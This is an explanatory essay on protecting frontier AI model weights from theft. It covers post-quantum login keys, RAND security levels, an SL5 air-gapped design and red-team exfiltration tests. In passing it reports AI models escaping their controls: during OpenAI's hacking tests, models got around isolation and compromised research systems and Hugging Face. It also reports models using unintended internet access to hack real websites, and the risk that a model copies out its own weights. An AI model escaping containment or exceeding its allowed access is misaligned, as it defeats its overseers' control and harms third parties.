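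A company only has to replace its login keys before a quantum attack becomes practical, because an old signature is useless once the server has stopped accepting the key. Encrypted traffic needs protection sooner, because a thief can record it now and read it later. If he has copied a company's encrypted weights and recorded the message that carried their decryption key, a later attack on that message would give him the model. The connections to the key server should therefore move to post-quantum encryption first, which is mostly a software change. Valsorda recommends the same order for systems in general.

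### Why chips take longer to replace

A company can update the software on thousands of servers overnight. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to replace algorithms without interrupting operations, and many security chips don't have it. Moving a national card program to a new signature algorithm takes a long series of steps:

1. The standards body adds the algorithm to the card's specification.
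2. Chip makers design a card that can run it, and laboratories test the card.
3. The certificate authority creates new top-level keys and starts issuing the new certificates.
4. Administrators update every server, door reader and computer that handles the card.
5. Each holder gets a new card.
6. The servers stop accepting the old cards and the old authority.

The login is not secure until the last step, when systems stop trusting the old certificate authority. Hurst explains that an attacker who can forge that authority's certificates can still get into any system that trusts it, even if every honest user has a new card.

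If 1,500 workstations each issued a card every 15 minutes for eight hours a day, they could replace 3 million cards in about 63 working days. The other steps could take longer because they involve many more organizations. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, a system for signing internet addresses. Federal agencies had to adopt it by December 2009, but almost 17 years later NIST still finds federal addresses without signatures.

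Testing may also cause delays. NIST officials told CyberScoop that staff losses had slowed their testing of the cryptographic products in the queue, although they had recently tested their first post-quantum product. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order sets deadlines of 2030 for encryption keys and 2031 for signatures in the government's most important systems, and 2035 for everything else.

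An AI company can replace its login keys much faster. If 200 people can reach the weights and each needs two new devices at $100, the hardware costs $40,000. Replacing a cluster of 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. NVIDIA's use of P-384 makes replacing the chips less urgent, but a company buying its next cluster should ask whether their attestation can move to a new algorithm.

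Replacing a device too quickly can also make security worse. Garrett guesses that extracting a key from a TPM costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. As long as breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in a chip is probably still safer than a stronger key in a file, because malware can copy the file for free.

### Post-quantum cards and keys

Google and ETH Zurich demonstrated a FIDO key with a post-quantum signature in 2023. Thales announced a certified post-quantum smart card in 2025, and Yubico began testing a new YubiKey on November 3, 2026. According to Yubico's *PQC Beta Program*, the device uses the NIST standards ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for exchanging encryption keys, and works with existing FIDO and PIV systems. It has a new security chip, so older YubiKeys can't get these features through an update. Yubico offers it for testing only.

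Post-quantum signatures are hard to fit on small devices. A P-256 signature is 64 bytes and an RSA-2048 signature is 256, while the smallest standard version of ML-DSA needs 2,420. Its public key adds 1,312 bytes, and a certificate contains both. *Passkeys in the post-quantum era* (Thiers, 2026) lists attestation, certificates and secure channels among the parts of FIDO that also need work.

A post-quantum algorithm doesn't protect against the other two kinds of failure. The new chips run new code, which could generate weak keys or leak good ones, just as Infineon's did. The algorithms are also newer and less studied than RSA and elliptic curves, which is why Schneier was initially surprised that the NSA would recommend them so urgently. For the few logins that can release model weights, a company could require each request to have two signatures, one with ML-DSA and one with RSA-3072 or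 P-384. A thief would then have to break both algorithms. If the two keys were in chips from different makers, a single maker's mistake wouldn't expose both.

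## How strong a thief the labs must stop, and at what cost

Requiring two signatures for each release of the weights would be a very small burden on an AI company, but moving its researchers into shielded rooms without an internet connection would be a large one. Whether it needs such rooms depends on whom it wants to stop. Criminals may well pass over a company that has hardware keys and output limits, because easier targets exist. A state that wants one particular model can't switch to an easier target, and it can recruit employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and save up software flaws that nobody else knows about.

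### The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level at which RAND expects a company to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. The newspaper got the rating from two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3." Reuters could not independently verify the story.

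Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterized the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The complaint is fair, because an outsider can't see the output limit or the list of people with access. But an outsider can miss weaknesses as easily as controls, and Anthropic's own account supports much the same conclusion. Faisal reports that in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company put sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer, itself included, has good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Leaving out sophisticated insiders probably puts Anthropic short of SL3 in at least that respect.

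There is less public evidence about OpenAI's rating, but the company has described one relevant failure. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that, during internal hacking tests, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests but still expected the isolation to hold. Companies rely on the same kind of barriers to stop thieves from copying weights to outside systems.

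A single level also doesn't show which measures a company has in place. Because the levels are cumulative, a company with excellent output limits but one missing SL2 measure would rate below SL2, and "just below SL3" could mean one unfinished item or twenty. The August report is also somewhat dated. It covers events only up to July 15, according to thezvi, and Anthropic was running prototype isolated environments by October.

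Both companies evidently expect spies to target them. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the head of Strider, which sells intelligence about such threats, as saying that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider profits when companies believe this, but the labs are acting on it, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA.

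### What SL4 and SL5 add

At SL4, RAND recommends that a company keep its weights in isolated storage, supervise anyone who works near them, and enforce the output limit in hardware. It recommends two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4, and eight at SL5. At SL5, it also bars any means of recovering the decryption keys.

Eight layers may be warranted because a state can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that a capable attacker gets past any one layer 30 percent of the time, that the layers fail independently, and that the attacker makes 20 attempts.

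| Level | Layers | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | 9% | 85% |
| SL4 | 4 | 0.8% | 15% |
| SL5 | 8 | 0.007% | 0.13% |

The same arithmetic helps explain how RAND's experts could disagree so widely. Those who thought SL3 was enough against any attacker would be about right if a state got past each layer only 1 percent of the time, since it would then have a 0.2 percent chance of getting through two layers in 20 attempts. Those who doubted that anything would seriously hinder a major state would be right if it got past each layer 90 percent of the time, since a single attempt would then have a 43 percent chance of getting through all eight layers. Nobody has published a measurement of the success rate per layer for an AI company.

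A bribed administrator or a chip with a hidden flaw could also open several layers at once. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues addresses one such case by requiring two encryption devices, from different manufacturers, on every link between buildings, so that a spy agency would have to defeat both to read the traffic. The same rule would be hard to apply to accelerators, because so few companies make them.

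### An isolated network for the most capable models

Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft to stop an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They would put model development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connection. Systems that hold the weights would sit in closed-off parts of that network called weight enclaves. Each enclave would be within a single building and have a physical cap on the data that can leave.

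A company could not sell access over the internet to a model that it kept on such a network. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more doing research inside the company than answering customers. A model doing internal research also has less to send out. The company could discard the model's working notes before passing on an answer, or have the model write a plan and let weaker models outside the enclave carry it out. The draft doesn't set the cap and lists the right threshold as an open question.

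Distributed training is harder to accommodate. Enclaves are not allowed to connect to each other directly, so any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. The difficulty is how seldom data can be exchanged. Machines that train together normally exchange results throughout the run, but one delivery a day would allow only 60 exchanges in a 60-day run. The transfer rate is adequate, since a van that takes two hours to deliver two terabytes moves about 280 megabytes a second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with daily deliveries, but acknowledge that training across several sites may prove infeasible.

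The buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. They would have no windows, except where safety codes require them, and nobody could bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. Metal shielding would stop radio signals from leaking out. The racks that hold the weights would also need shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

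### Where a card fits in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues' section on authentication covers only accelerators and has no rule for how employees log in. This omission isn't a rejection of cards, because the draft lists only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and companies would add these to existing government requirements for high-security systems. A company can buy hardware keys for all its staff in weeks, so it doesn't need to start now.

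Employees would have to pass a multi-factor check to enter the protected area. Every entrance would have a small chamber with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person following the first. Thiergart and colleagues say the chamber also prevents people from sharing credentials, but the case of Linwei Ding's badge suggests that this works only if one of the factors is a fingerprint or something else that people can't lend.

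Cards could also help enforce the two-person rule. The draft's methods include split knowledge, which divides a secret so that neither person's part reveals anything about the whole. For example, to split the toy key 58203, the company generates a random number, say 91746, and gives it to one employee. It then subtracts each digit of that number from the matching digit of the key, adding ten where the result is negative, and gives the answer, 67567, to another employee. Adding the two numbers digit by digit and dropping the tens restores the key. To someone who has only one of the numbers, every five-digit key remains equally likely.

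Each employee could keep one part of the secret in a chip that releases it only after a PIN and a touch. The computer that joins the parts would briefly hold the complete secret, so it would need as much protection as the key-management service.

### Access for tens of people or hundreds

RAND's experts also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with authorized access to the low tens. The argument for a small group is stronger against a state than against a criminal, because a state can study everyone on the list and approach the person with the largest debts or with relatives it can threaten. Each person added gives the state another chance to find someone vulnerable.

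Thiergart and colleagues would let only the most thoroughly vetted people enter the protected area without an escort, and would require two authorized people to be there at all times. The two-person rule limits how small the vetted group can be. Keeping two people in a building around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. A company with five such buildings would need at least 42 people to meet this requirement.

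Each researcher would also need either the highest level of vetting or an escort, because every terminal on the isolated network has to be inside a protected area. If one escort could watch four researchers, a team of 200 without that vetting would need 50 escorts on duty.

But people can work in the building without being able to copy the weights. Only tested and signed programs may run inside the enclave, so even if hundreds of people submit programs, only a few dozen might be able to change the enclave or approve what runs there. That would mostly satisfy those who want to limit access to a small group, although the reviewers would become obvious targets for spies to recruit.

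Vetting is the weak point for a private company. In the SL5 draft, employees fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and the company interviews the most trusted group and their references. It rescreens employees every 13 to 18 months, depending on their access. The company can use only sources legally open to private employers, and Thiergart and colleagues think it may need the government's help. Rosen also wants the government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist expertise (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Government vetting would be better but still fallible, since Edward Snowden worked inside the NSA.

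### The cost in research speed

Mehta reports that Rosen named isolation from outside networks, tighter supply chains and restricted access as the main improvements the companies need, and that these could slow the development of their models. Opponents of strict security think it isn't worth the delay, because a company that falls behind loses customers and researchers, and its rivals may take less care with safety.

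A rough comparison shows when the opponents would be right. Suppose a theft would wipe out a company's whole lead over its nearest rival. Judged by the lead alone, a security program pays for itself if

reduction in the yearly chance of theft × lead in months > share of research speed lost × 12

With a six-month lead and a 10 percent slowdown, the company gives up 1.2 months of progress a year, so the program has to cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. With a 30 percent slowdown, it would have to cut the chance by more than 60 points, which is possible only if theft is already more likely than not. The opponents therefore have a good commercial case against the most disruptive measures unless theft is quite likely.

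This comparison leaves out the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else. If a thief used the model to attack hospitals or design a weapon, the company would bear only a small part of the damage. A company that weighs only its own lead will therefore spend too little on security, which is the best argument for regulation. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more," and OpenAI itself has called on governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control.

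A company can also prepare for strict security before adopting it. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants companies to build the facilities and order the chips now, so that they could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that hosts the project, gives a target of three to six months. Researchers would work normally until the company had a model that justified the restrictions.

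The drawback is that the company must decide up to six months before it has such a model. Intruders who got in earlier might still be in its systems, and the company could not recover anything they had already copied. The timetable is also tight. Thiergart and colleagues aim for 2028 or 2029 and note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The institute thinks that, on the current path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

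A company that has already stopped training for other reasons could use the time to move. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) links to a report that Anthropic has put off its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027. That delay is long enough to move some equipment and change who has access, but not to build a shielded facility.

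### Stolen methods

A rival that learns how a company trains its models may not need the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study published in July, applies the framework for weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 ways of stealing them, compared with 38 for weights. A thief can get some insights from a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

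Output limits can't stop such a theft, and a login protects documents but not what people remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalization, where each person learns only the insights their own work requires. If a company has 20 important methods and every researcher knows all of them, a spy needs to recruit only one researcher. If each researcher knows only four, the spy must recruit at least five, and each person approached might report it.

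Protecting insights burdens a company more than guarding a file, because researchers get many of their ideas from other teams. The study's two lowest security levels mostly extend ordinary corporate security. At the top two, a company might have to restrict remote work, travel and communication, and some measures could take years and need government support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each company decide which insights justify this protection, rather than recommending it for all of them.

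Anthropic and OpenAI are already restricting access to their cryptographic findings, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). They also acknowledged that secrecy may not last, saying that "American labs are not the only research labs."

A criminal group, or a state with few advanced chips, gains far more from stealing the weights than from stealing the methods. It can use the model as soon as it has enough machines to run it, whereas with only the methods it would still have to gather data and pay for a training run. Some people conclude that guarding the weights achieves little, since a rival can steal the methods instead. That is more plausible for a rival with large clusters, which may prefer the methods because it can reuse them in every later model.

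### Open models and the length of a lead

Another objection comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. If the best open model is only six months behind, a thief who steals a frontier model gains six months at most. By this argument, protecting so short a lead isn't worth years of inconvenience to a company.

A short lead also makes protection easier, because the defense only has to hold until the lead is gone. Even with a limit 50 times looser than RAND's 400 kilobytes an hour, stealing 100 gigabytes would take nearly seven months, and by then the thief could download something just as good for free. The objection is therefore a reason to prefer cheap measures such as output limits to expensive ones such as shielded buildings, but not to leave the weights unguarded.

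Six months can also matter a great deal. A thief who, in December 2026, stole a model that can find weaknesses in cryptography could use it while most organizations were still replacing their vulnerable systems. Open models compete with the models a company sells, but the company may keep a better one for itself, so its lead may be longer than it looks from outside. Thezvi points out that the August risk report describes a model that Anthropic uses only internally and that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

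### Tests that could settle the dispute

The fact that nobody has reported a theft of weights from OpenAI or Anthropic is weak evidence that their defenses work. A state would keep such a theft quiet, and the Office of Personnel Management took almost a year to notice the intruder in its files. A company could learn more by hiring a red team, a group of testers who act as attackers, and giving it an insider's credentials:

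1. The company puts a decoy file on its real system, as large as the weights and with the same protection.
2. It gives the testers an employee's laptop, hardware key and PIN. In a harder version, it also gives them full control of one server, to stand in for a software flaw that only a state knows about.
3. The testers try to get the file out, without warning to the security staff.
4. An outside auditor records how much data left and how long the staff took to notice.

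The auditor should count the test as a successful theft if a tenth of the file gets out, because RAND advises companies to assume a thief needs no more than that.

One failed attempt would show little. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That upper limit falls to about 10 percent after 30 failures and 1 percent after about 300. No company will stage 300 full break-ins, but it could test each layer separately and more often. Those tests would also supply the success rate that RAND's experts disagree about. The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues adopt for preventing theft already calls for regular exfiltration tests, but lets each organization decide how often to run them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published results of such a test with an insider's credentials.

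Outsiders need more access too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It did not cover the security of the weights. The reviewers worked only from the report, and Anthropic had the right to block or redact their review, although it removed nothing. METR expects better terms in future because Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

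A company's confidence in its own safeguards is weak evidence that they work. Anthropic's August report disclosed a gap in its safety filters that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed, according to ai.rud.is. The Next Web gave the scale in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Thezvi also cites an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. Thezvi therefore doubts that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying its own weights out. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model as a kind of insider, but leave specific defenses against one to a later version of their standard.

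Audits would matter even at SL5. The draft would have a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification is meaningful.

A company could also publish how much productivity it loses to strict security. Anthropic has been measuring this loss in its isolated environments. If the loss were 3 percent, a company with a six-month lead would need to cut the yearly chance of theft by only six percentage points to come out ahead, and the argument about research speed would be much weaker.
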